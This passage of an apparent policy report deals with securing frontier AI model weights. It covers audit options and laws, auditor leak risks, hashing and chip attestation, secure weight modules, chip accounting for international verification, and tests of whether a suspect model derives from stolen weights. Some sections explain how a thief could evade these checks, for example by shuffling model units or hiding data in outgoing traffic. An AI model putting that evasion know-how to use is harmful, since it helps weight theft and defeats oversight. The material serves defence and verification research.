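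The organisations that set up these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission had assumed that they would, because companies were run by "prudent businessmen", but it abandoned that assumption after NUMEC.

Mitch and colleagues sketch four options for AI. Under the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to set standards for developers of high-risk models. The institute would approve each company's security plan, inspect its premises and run its own test attacks. It could impose penalties, publish violations and suspend a company's operations.

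A second option would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government. An outside assessor would audit the company, which could lose its authorisation if it fell short. Under a third option, an industry consortium would certify companies after an outside audit, list them publicly and remove those that failed. The last option would set no compulsory standards. The government would share intelligence with developers that wanted it and help them test their defences and vet their staff.

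| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Success in limiting the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Only the first option is rated able to defend against hostile states. The ratings are judgments about systems that don't exist, and they assume each would work roughly as designed. The Select Agent Program had legal authority and its own inspectors, and GAO still found it fell short on independence and expertise. A new AI institute would have to compete for experts with the companies it inspected.

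Mitch and colleagues think the right option depends on how serious the risks from AI are and whether companies already have enough commercial reason to protect their weights. They think government enforcement may be justified if AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that a more moderate view of the risks may favour the lighter options.

Whichever option a government chose, auditors would need an agreed way to test security. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. They ranked auditing protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance, one place above the secure weight module. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, followed by better sharing of information about incidents.

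Gekker and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and security tests to AI developers and governments. The other two co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. RAND had independent reviewers look specifically for this kind of bias. The disclosure is unusually full, and auditors who work in the field are likely to know what it lacks, but the ranking is still weak evidence that audits deserve priority over other measures.

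### What the law covers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover information security, according to Brundage and colleagues. But a law can cover weight security without requiring an outsider to check it.

As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They must follow the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require a third party to test how they guard the weights. They can redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

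The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A thief who copies a model and uses it quietly may never cause an injury that anyone can trace to the theft. The developer might then know its weights were stolen without having to report it under that provision.

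The EU's code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. They send reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code also requires them to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within days. The AI Office would therefore learn of some thefts that the public doesn't hear about, but only if the company had noticed them.

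New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Brundage and colleagues group it with California's law in their comparison and conclude that both only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour.

### Cost, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Audit fees are small compared with the cost of the models. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be 1.3% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, and newer models have generally cost more. An audit also takes security engineers away from fixing weaknesses to answer questions. Even so, money is a poor reason for a leading developer to refuse an audit, and a better one for a small company with a single model.

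A careful company will find the cost of audits harder to justify if competitors with weaker security pay nothing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to audited companies and that governments could require audits before buying AI for health care or defence. But they point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritise selling anything yet. Customers have no influence over such a company, even though its weights may be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. Only a legal requirement or pressure from investors is likely to get these companies audited.

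Auditors are scarce, and many people who know the most about leading models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let other experts who own shares do limited technical work if they disclosed their holdings. They also suggest training academic researchers and protecting auditors who act in good faith from lawsuits. Without that protection, a small audit firm might refuse the riskiest clients, since a single claim for damages could exceed everything it earns.

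The shortage should be less severe for weight security than for questions such as whether a model will deceive its users. Banks and other companies have long hired specialists to break into their computers and report how they did it. These testers already know how to examine passwords, networks and approval systems, though they would need help understanding how AI companies store and run their models.

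Box-ticking is a more serious problem. A company that has to show two-person approval can install software that requires a second click, and its employees can approve one another's requests without reading them. An auditor with a checklist would record that the control existed. An auditor who could design her own test might have an employee ask for weights without a good reason and see whether a colleague refused.

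Brundage and colleagues also worry that standards can take years to change while AI changes within months. They want lasting rules about what an audit should achieve and more flexible ones about how to achieve it. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changed. For example, a developer that started storing weights with a new cloud company would need a new check of that copy. An oversight body would inspect the auditors, repeat some of their work, and have the power to withdraw their accreditation.

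Financial auditing has many of these features but still sometimes fails, as it did at Enron and Wirecard, which both had outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite these cases to argue for stricter auditor independence and for making clear what an audit can't detect. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, a developer could receive a clean report while committing fraud.

### Auditors as a route for leaks

An outside auditor could expose the weights she is supposed to help protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI, divides this risk into parts to make it manageable. The paper draws on three online workshops and consultations with individual experts, involving 39 people in all.

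They distinguish seven risks. An evaluator might steal the model, learn enough to reconstruct its abilities, alter it, or get around its safeguards. Someone might expose information by accident or steal the evaluator's password, and access might continue after it should have ended. A table gives each risk a provisional severity rating for each of six types of access, from asking the model questions to inspecting its internal workings and the computers it runs on. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat every evaluator as if she were about to receive the weights.

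The framework also assigns precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. It applies the familiar security principles of giving people only the access they need, limiting how long it lasts, and assuming that an attacker will get in somewhere. The contractors who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview show why the precautions have to cover outside organisations' systems as well as the developer's own.

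Google supported the project, and staff of leading AI companies took part in the workshops. These companies have an interest in rules that restrict evaluators, although evaluators took part too. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their severity ratings are not exhaustive and that their framework covers independent evaluators of closed models but not government regulators.

An auditor of custody needs less access to the model than many of these evaluators. She never has to hold the weights, because an employee can calculate a hash while she watches. But she may need to read the very caveats that Anthropic redacted in August, which would also interest an attacker.

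Besides clean rooms, Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the audit so that each team member sees only part of the most sensitive information. This limits how much any one auditor could reveal, but it also makes the team more likely to miss a weakness that involves several parts of the company, such as a well-guarded main store whose backups go to a poorly guarded partner. At least one person would have to see enough of the whole to notice such a weakness.

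## Hardware and cryptographic proof of where weights are held

Several groups of researchers are working on ways for a developer to prove facts about its weights without showing them to anyone, so that an auditor can't leak them. The simplest method already works and requires few resources, but it gives weak evidence of custody. Methods that would give stronger evidence depend on hardware that nobody has finished building.

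### Committing to a file

A developer can make a cryptographic commitment by hashing its weight file and giving the hash to an outside body, which records the date. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, because nobody could guess a trillion numbers and test the guess. If someone hashes the file again a year later and the two hashes match, the file is identical to the one the developer had on the recorded date.

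If a large file has only a single hash, a verifier must read the whole file to check any part of it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers on secured servers, avoids this by using a Merkle tree. A program cuts the file into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats the grouping until only one 32-byte hash is left. The imaginary developer's 1-terabyte serving version would have about 244 million blocks and need four rounds of grouping. To check a block, a verifier needs only that block and the hashes that connect it to the final hash.

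The tree is about 0.8% of the model's size. Tinfoil needed 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package and hash a 554-gigabyte model, so the 1-terabyte version would take about 24 minutes at the same speed.

The outside body receives a 32-byte hash. It can use this hash to test correctness, as the developer's staff do with the hashes in their register, but the developer can't secretly change the outside body's copy.

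A match is not evidence that the developer alone holds the weights, since copying a file leaves it unchanged. It is also not evidence that the commitments cover every file, because the developer chooses which files to commit to.

The result also depends on whose computer does the hashing. An inspector who reads the hash off the developer's screen is trusting the developer's software. She needs either her own computer beside the disk or a chip whose signature she has reason to trust.

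### Attestation by the chip

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an area that shields data and code from the rest of the machine while the processor works on them. Even the machine's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read what is inside. Recent AI chips from Nvidia offer a version of this. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it is loading and signs the result with a private key stored in the chip. The verifier receives this signed report, called an attestation, and compares the hash in it with the hash of the program she approved.

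An ordinary attestation doesn't cover model weights, because the chip measures what is present at start-up and the program loads the weights from disk afterwards. A machine could therefore produce a genuine attestation report and then load a different model.

Tinfoil closes the gap by having the chip also measure a 32-byte commitment to the weights and the part of the operating system that checks the weights against it. That part checks every block as the machine reads it, and returns an error if the block doesn't match. The attestation then shows that the machine can't load any other weights from that disk. Loading takes about 80% longer on a fast disk, but the model runs at full speed once it is in memory. These figures are Tinfoil's own measurements of its product, although it has published the code.

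Attestation can also give some evidence of sole possession if the developer combines it with encryption. The developer sends a cloud partner an encrypted copy of the weights and releases the key only to machines that return the right attestation. The partner then stores a file it can't read. Gekker and colleagues note that this would let a developer run its models on hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. But the evidence covers only the encrypted copy, because the partner's chips can't attest to what happened to the readable original from which the developer made it.

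An attestation doesn't show where the chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that could show their rough location by answering signed queries from servers around the world. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the query must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers could narrow down the location, provided the chip's private key has never left it.

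Hardware and cryptographic proofs are weakest against whoever owns the building. A trusted execution environment can keep out a dishonest administrator, but Gekker and colleagues write that designers didn't build these environments to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Even the most advanced installations rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. In a custody check, the party under suspicion is often the one with years of physical access to the chips.

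The record so far doesn't inspire confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Finding flaws is partly a sign that people are looking, and manufacturers can fix many of them with an update. Flaws in the silicon itself can't be fixed without replacing the chips. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million AI chips for data centres in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

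The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the technology usable today for small-scale, low-sensitivity computations. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. The Initiative thinks data centres need serious investment before they can use it for extremely sensitive computations. Computations involving the weights of a leading model are presumably that sensitive.

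### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would replace the dozens of components with one single-purpose device. The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues describes it as hardware that stores the weights and does all the computation with them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. From outside the boundary, people could only send questions and receive answers, and perhaps use a few other fixed functions.

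The device would store the weights in a memory that it can write only once. Questions, intermediate results and answers would use a separate memory, and the fixed connections between the two could not carry weights out. A second, independent circuit would monitor for any operation that running the model doesn't require. If the device detected tampering, it would erase itself.

The closest existing devices are hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that organisations use to guard cryptographic keys. Those contain fairly simple chips, whereas the new module would need to hold a full AI accelerator, which is much harder to protect and produces far more heat and data.

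Before anyone loads the weights, the verifier would receive an attestation that the module is genuine and correctly configured. Once the weights were loaded, even the developer's own staff couldn't take them out. A verifier could then track the modules much like canisters of material, by numbering them, counting them and checking that none was missing. The count would be meaningful because the contents couldn't be in two places at once.

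That would be the best evidence of sole possession any of these mechanisms could provide, but it would cover only the period after the weights entered the module. The module is designed to run models, whereas training requires changing the weights repeatedly. The developer would therefore train the model on ordinary chips and then transfer it, and a copy might already exist by then.

The module's answers also reveal something about the weights, since other companies can train imitations of the model on those answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem. They suggest research on limiting how much each answer reveals, and note that hardware security modules rely on decades of such research, which has no equivalent for AI models.

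The module also has practical drawbacks. The agenda sets a target of less than a 10% slowdown, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The device might not work with all existing AI software and cloud systems, and engineers couldn't look inside it to find out why a model was misbehaving. Someone would also have to hold the keys that control updates. The chip manufacturer usually holds them in today's trusted execution environments, but a foreign government might not accept that arrangement.

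In July 2026 the complete module was likely several years from production. Leading firms estimated that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would alone take 18 months to 4 years. The device has no working prototype, so these forecasts could easily be too optimistic.

### Accounting for chips instead of files

If two rival governments wanted to check on each other, each would suspect the other's companies, chip suppliers and regulators of working together. Researchers who have studied this case mostly propose tracking chips. A *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the US, covering a paper by its researchers Scher and Thiergart, lists three goals: tracking where AI chips are, verifying that known chips aren't doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise includes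 the amount, use and location of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

Chips are easier to track because they are physical and come from few factories. Baker and colleagues focused on computing power rather than data and algorithms partly because stored files take up so little space. Because files are so small, tracking chips is much less useful for finding copies of a finished model than for finding where someone is training a leading one.

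Hardware matters to custody because weights are useful only on chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could monitor every running copy of a model by using strong security to keep its weights inside a data centre and then watching the data centre closely. If a few known sites held all the copies, inspectors could concentrate on those. They would have to establish that the declared sites are doing what the holder says, that the sites are doing nothing else, and that there are no other sites.

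Baker and colleagues adapted their version of this scheme from an IAEA framework. The holder declares which chips it has and what it used them for, including the models and data, through systems that keep the contents confidential. To test the declaration, the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of the declared work on a small cluster of computers that both sides have secured. The verifier controls the machines inside the cluster, and the holder controls what information leaves it.

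The verifier then does compute accounting, which resembles closing a material balance. If the imaginary developer's 20,000 chips run all day for 30 days, they provide 14.4 million chip-hours, and the declared work should account for nearly all of them. The verifier can estimate the total from power meters and other sensors. If the estimate is uncertain by 2%, 288,000 chip-hours could be missing without anyone noticing. That equals 400 chips running for the whole month, enough for 40 copies of the 1-terabyte model at ten chips each.

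An undeclared training run on thousands of chips would stand out from that error, but a few undeclared copies of a model wouldn't. Baker and colleagues limit their paper to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so such copies fall outside its scope. Compute accounting can therefore provide much better evidence that nobody is training a secret model at a declared site than that nobody is running an extra copy of a known one.

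The search for undeclared sites has the same limitation. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and ask to see particular chips where the records say they are. If a country has a million registered chips and 10,000 of them have gone to a secret data centre, checking about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten have gone, enough to run one stolen copy, the same chance requires about 259,000 checks, by the formula used for the canisters. Chip inspections also cannot find a copy that is only stored on a disk, because storing weights requires no AI chips.

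Satellite images, inspections of suspect buildings and records from suppliers of cooling and power equipment can help find large sites. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, especially as companies learn to spread one training run over several places.

Declaring sites can show a rival where to attack, as Iran's experience shows. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both could retaliate if attacked, and a country that couldn't might be less willing to declare its sites.

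### Six layers of evidence

No single source of evidence about a rival state would be reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ones. They intend each to cover the whole check on its own, so that a cheat would have to evade all of them at once. They rate them for rules on large-scale AI, and discuss the containment of weights only briefly. The last column follows that discussion:

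| Layer | What the verifier gets | Use for containing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's code, models and data | Could show that copies stay encrypted and that only approved chips can read them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Could show that every use of the model is known |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Weak, because a small use disappears in the measurement error |
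| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Weak, because running a copy takes few people |
| Interviews with staff | Answers, and contradictions between them | Weak, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Weak, for the same reason |

The last three layers are the most ready for use, since governments have long used them in other fields. They work best when a violation needs many accomplices. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so hiding a project of that size would be difficult, but two or three people could keep quiet about a file of weights. The layers that could help most with weights still need years of development.

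The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposal that falls under both of the first two rows. It puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it may exchange data with. The second function is more valuable for custody because it could stop weights from passing to a chip outside the approved group. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying that taps able to see all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them.

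A device that can restrict a chip also gives power to whoever controls the device. A hostile verifier might use it to shut down the other side's data centres during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. This would protect the holder but could also let its allies block enforcement.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checks on data centres appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, including building special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first, but that inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until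 researchers make substantial progress. These estimates are compatible because all assume an effort that had barely started. In 2024 one fund granted $4.1 million for work on FlexHEGs.

### A design that needs no shared trust in chips

The hardest unsolved problem in these proposals is how to trust chips that someone else has made. A verifier has no good way to prove that a processor from a rival's factory has no hidden functions, and the holder has the same worry about the verifier's equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

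Cankaya, also at MIRI, recommends giving up on shared trust in chips. In his design each side trusts only its own, and the two sides check each other's results. It builds on Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. The system would work roughly like this:

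1. The holder groups its AI chips into units of perhaps a few hundred, and only monitored cables connect each unit to anything else.
2. A tap on each cable hashes all the traffic. The verifier receives the hashes and nothing else, and the holder stores the traffic itself.
3. The holder receives a copy of the same hashes through a glass splitter and recalculates them, which confirms that the tap isn't sending out secrets.
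4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The data goes into a sealed room in the holder's data centre with at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the holder, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each reruns the declared computation to see whether it produces the recorded traffic.
6. If all the systems agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

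The parts both sides have to inspect are simple optical ones, such as two glass fibres fused together. The sixth step works only if different computers get exactly the same answer. Results from AI chips can differ in the last digits depending on the order in which the chips add numbers, so the holder has to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

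This could give better evidence about smuggled weights than counting bytes. The thief who added 0.25% to the imaginary developer's outgoing text could escape a byte count, but the hidden data wouldn't match any declared computation. If the verifier challenged 1,000 random pieces over the 100 days the theft would take, she would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one piece of hidden data. With 3,000 challenges, the chance would be 99.9%. A larger data centre wouldn't require more challenges, as long as the hidden share stayed the same.

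Those figures hold only if the taps cover every cable, rerunning the work always exposes false data, and nobody carries the weights out by hand. Cankaya makes physical security a precondition, with continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch.

An optional part of the design checks whether a machine has deleted its copy of the weights, which neither a register nor an auditor can otherwise confirm. The verifier fills all of the machine's memory and disks with random data and then asks for pieces of it at random. If the machine has 1 terabyte of space and can produce any part of 1 terabyte of random data on demand, it has no room left for weights. The verifier also times the replies to check that the data is on that machine, which can read its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds but would need 1,000 to 2,000 to fetch data from another machine. Filling the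 memory of a whole unit would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. A successful check is good evidence that one machine no longer has a copy, but it doesn't rule out a backup elsewhere. Experiments are at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone.

Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data used. A developer could prove that weights matching its commitment had produced a particular answer without putting the weights on anyone else's computer. Generating these proofs is slow. In one system, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens of text for a model with 13 billion parameters, so 300 such checks would take about 67 hours. A faster system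 would still prove only that the developer has the weights, and a thief with a copy could produce the same proof.

The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites readers to find its mistakes. Cankaya wants a system that builders can assemble from available parts and install within weeks or months, preferably for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But nobody has built one of the main components, a device with fixed circuits that removes hidden signals from the traffic. It is also unclear how much of a real data centre's traffic a verifier could reproduce. A hash mismatch could result from a stray particle flipping a bit, a software fault or deception. Nuclear inspectors face the same kind of uncertainty when they can't account for some of the material. Cankaya leaves the procedure for resolving hash mismatches to negotiators.

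### Three sites and one hash

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. On 1 April it declares that the weights are at three sites, two of its own and one belonging to a cloud partner, and gives a verifier one hash. On 1 June the verifier gets the access she wants, including taps and guards at all three sites. Assume that all her equipment works.

| Evidence | What she can conclude | What she can't |
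|---|---|---|
| She hashes the file at each site on her own computer | All three sites have the committed file | That the sites have no other versions |
| Chips at the partner's site send attestations | Those chips loaded the committed file | What any other chips loaded |
| The developer gives the key only to those chips | The partner can't read its encrypted copy | That the partner never had a readable one |
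| Taps, cameras and guards from 1 June | It is unlikely that anyone has taken the weights from the sites since then | That nobody took them earlier |
| A sample of registered chips | There is probably no large fourth site | That nobody has a disk, or ten chips |

The single hash does not cover the developer's checkpoints, compressed versions and research variants, any of which might be nearly as useful to a thief as the committed file. The verifier therefore needs a commitment for every version and needs to know that the list is complete.

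Even a complete list would not account for the three months between 1 March and 1 June, which no later measurement can cover. To conclude that only the developer has the weights, she has to reason forwards from the start of training, when the weights are random numbers and there is nothing useful to steal. If every copy from then on stays in protected hardware, no copy can exist outside it at the end.

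That argument depends on four conditions. The training cluster has to be secure from the first useful checkpoint. Stored versions have to stay encrypted, with keys that only protected hardware can use. Each transfer has to go from one protected machine to another, and each reported deletion has to have happened. If the conditions are independent and the verifier is 95% confident in each, she can be only about 81% confident that all four hold.

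Training is the least protected stage. Gekker and colleagues write that work on confidential computing has focused primarily on running models, and the secure weight module would only run them. Cankaya's taps could cover training, but would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or a way to sample the much faster connections inside it.

If the chain of custody breaks, the developer can train another model from scratch under protection, at full cost. Training the old weights further would cost less, and the new version might have its own unbroken record, but anyone who had copied the old weights would already have most of what went into it.

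## Identifying model weights in someone else's hands

Guards and taps can't reveal a copy that someone took before they were installed, but the copy itself may turn up later. Someone might publish the file, as happened with LLaMA, or sell access to a model that seems suspiciously similar to the original. An investigator can then test whether the suspect model came from the original, without relying on the holder's inventory or logs. She doesn't need the holder's help if both models are public, but if the original is secret, the holder or someone it trusts has to take part.

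### Copied, derived or imitated

A suspect model can owe something to the original in three ways, and they mean different things for custody:

| What the suspect has | Same hash? | Similar weights? | Similar answers? | Did the weights leave the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights derived from the original by further training, compression or merging | No | Usually | Usually | Yes |
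| Its own weights, trained on the original's answers | No | No | Sometimes | No |

Weights that left the holder weren't necessarily stolen. In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing presented a model called Quasar 438B without saying that it was based on a Chinese model. Xataka's *La española Multiverse ha lanzado el modelo de IA más avanzado* reported that a model-ranking site listed Quasar as based on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). In December Multiverse Computing (2026) described the Quasar models as derived from GLM. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2's weights for anyone to use, so no one had lost custody of them.

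Evidence of imitation often comes from the holder's customer accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both weight files can compare the numbers directly. She then needs to know how likely a match as close as the one she finds would be if the models were unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines unrelated models as ones whose training started from separate sets of random numbers.

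A method for testing whether one model is derived from another uses the order of the small calculating units in each layer. Shuffling the units, along with their connections, doesn't change a model's answers, so unit 7 of one model should be no more similar to unit 7 of an unrelated model than to unit 300. But if one model is derived from the other, unit 7 of one still resembles unit 7 of the other, because further training adjusts the units without moving them.

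The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairs preserve the units' order. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so if a layer had only ten units, two unrelated models would have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of every unit pairing with the one in the same position. Real layers have far more units, and the test combines results from many layers.

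Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. They identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible probabilities of a chance match. The test linked one of the models to its ancestor, Meta's Llama 2, even after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

They also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data from different random starts. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values, and only one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

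A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which compares two sets of weights that a thief would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. Unlike the basic test, it doesn't give exact probabilities, but it separated related from unrelated pairs of models just as well. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can also compare models of different sizes.

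One of the basic tests also linked Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2. This shows which model the file was derived from, but not who leaked it.

### The dispute over Solar Open

A high similarity score means little unless the investigator knows how similar unrelated models are. On 30 December 2025 the South Korean start-up Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a model it had built for a government programme to develop independent Korean AI. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, head of another start-up, Sionic AI, wrote that the model appeared to be a fine-tuned copy of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Copying would have broken the programme's requirement to build models from scratch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

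Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which help keep the values inside a model within a manageable range. The newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (2026) reports that he found a cosine similarity of 0.989, where 1 means two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. He expected about 0.38 from independent models with a similar structure.

Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, replied at a briefing the next day that the similarity was a statistical illusion. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay close to it, so even unrelated models have similarity scores of about 0.99.

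Two lists of numbers can have a high cosine similarity just because all the numbers are near 1. For example, the cosine similarity of (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) is 0.99, although their ups and downs are unrelated. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, and for these lists it is exactly zero. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University recommended using it for LayerNorm weights. Dong-A Ilbo reported that it was close to zero for Solar Open and GLM.

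Kim also argued that the weights in question were only 0.000387% of the model. This defence is weaker, because that share of a model with 100 billion parameters is still 387,000 numbers, enough to identify a copy if their patterns had matched. Sungbin Lim, a statistician at Korea University, told the newspaper Kookmin Ilbo that investigators should look at how much the weights vary and at the actual differences between the two models' weights. He would be suspicious if unusually large or small values appeared in the same places in both models.

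Upstage then disclosed training logs and saved checkpoints, including a graph of the model's errors falling from a high starting point. This was good evidence that the model had started from random weights, although it came from the company under suspicion. By contrast, anyone could repeat the weight comparison, because both models were public.

Ko's original report disappeared from the internet. In a later post, he attributed another similarity to the models' nearly identical architecture and training code, according to Asia Business Daily's Korean coverage. He still said that Upstage had taken most of GLM's training code and should have disclosed this from the start. Kim said Upstage could not have taken the code because the main developers of open models don't publish their training code. Even if Ko was right about the code, Upstage could have trained its own weights.

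In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI accepted that a score of 0.99 has to be judged against the scores of other pairs of models. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within days, with a public apology and technical verification.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which questions the origin of a model called Pangu, did include other pairs. Most correlations among its twelve models were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the one between Pangu and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-14B was a clear outlier. But twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to establish how rarely unrelated models reach such a correlation. The outlier is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove where Pangu came from.

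### Testing the answers

Often the investigator can only send the suspect model questions. She can look for answers that the original gives and other models rarely do. Suppose she has 20 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the marked answer to each. The chance of exactly *k* matches is:

**C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k)**

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 20. There are 15,504 ways to choose five, which gives a chance of about 1.33 in a million of exactly five matches. Adding the chances of six or more brings the total to 1.37 in a million, or about 1 in 730,000.

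This assumes that the prompts are independent, meaning that an unrelated model that matches on one is no more likely to match on another. Shared training data could easily break that assumption. Suppose that one unrelated model in 100 has learned all 20 answers from the same web page, and the others know none of them. Each prompt still has a 1% chance of a match, but the chance of five or more matches is also 1%, over 7,000 times higher than if the prompts were independent.

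It is safer to measure false alarms on models known to be unrelated, as Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) did in *Stemma*. For each original model, they chose 40 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions that the model consistently answered with the same wrong answer and that an unrelated model rarely answered the same way. They asked the suspect model each question four times, with the options in different positions, and counted how often it gave the original's wrong answer.

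The test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set so that about 1% of unrelated pairs raised a false alarm, the test detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). It detected 93.5% in a separate trial that varied the instructions and settings under which the suspect models ran.

The 87.8% figure covers models that had been further trained, compressed, merged or distilled, all counted as related. A match therefore doesn't show whether someone has the weights or has only imitated the model. To find out, the investigator would need the suspect model's weights or evidence of how its developer trained it.

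A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for searching many models. If one model in 1,000 descends from the original, the test has an 87.8% chance of finding it but will also flag about ten unrelated models, so only about 8% of the matches would be real. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the sole basis for an accusation.

Results also depend heavily on how the investigator asks the questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its test found at least 80% of related pairs, and that at least 90% of the matches it found were real. In Zhang and colleagues' main trial, the same test detected only 19.4%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Many of the suspect models received questions in a chat format that wasn't used for the original model. When every model received plain text, the best of the older tests detected 81.6%.

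Zhang and colleagues' method requires the original model's probabilities for each possible answer, but only ordinary text from the suspect model. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* requires only sending questions to both models, so an outsider could use it without asking the holder.

Neither result covers everything a thief might do. Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Their questions came from a public collection, so a thief could train the stolen model to answer that kind of question differently. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models have.

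### Marks added in advance

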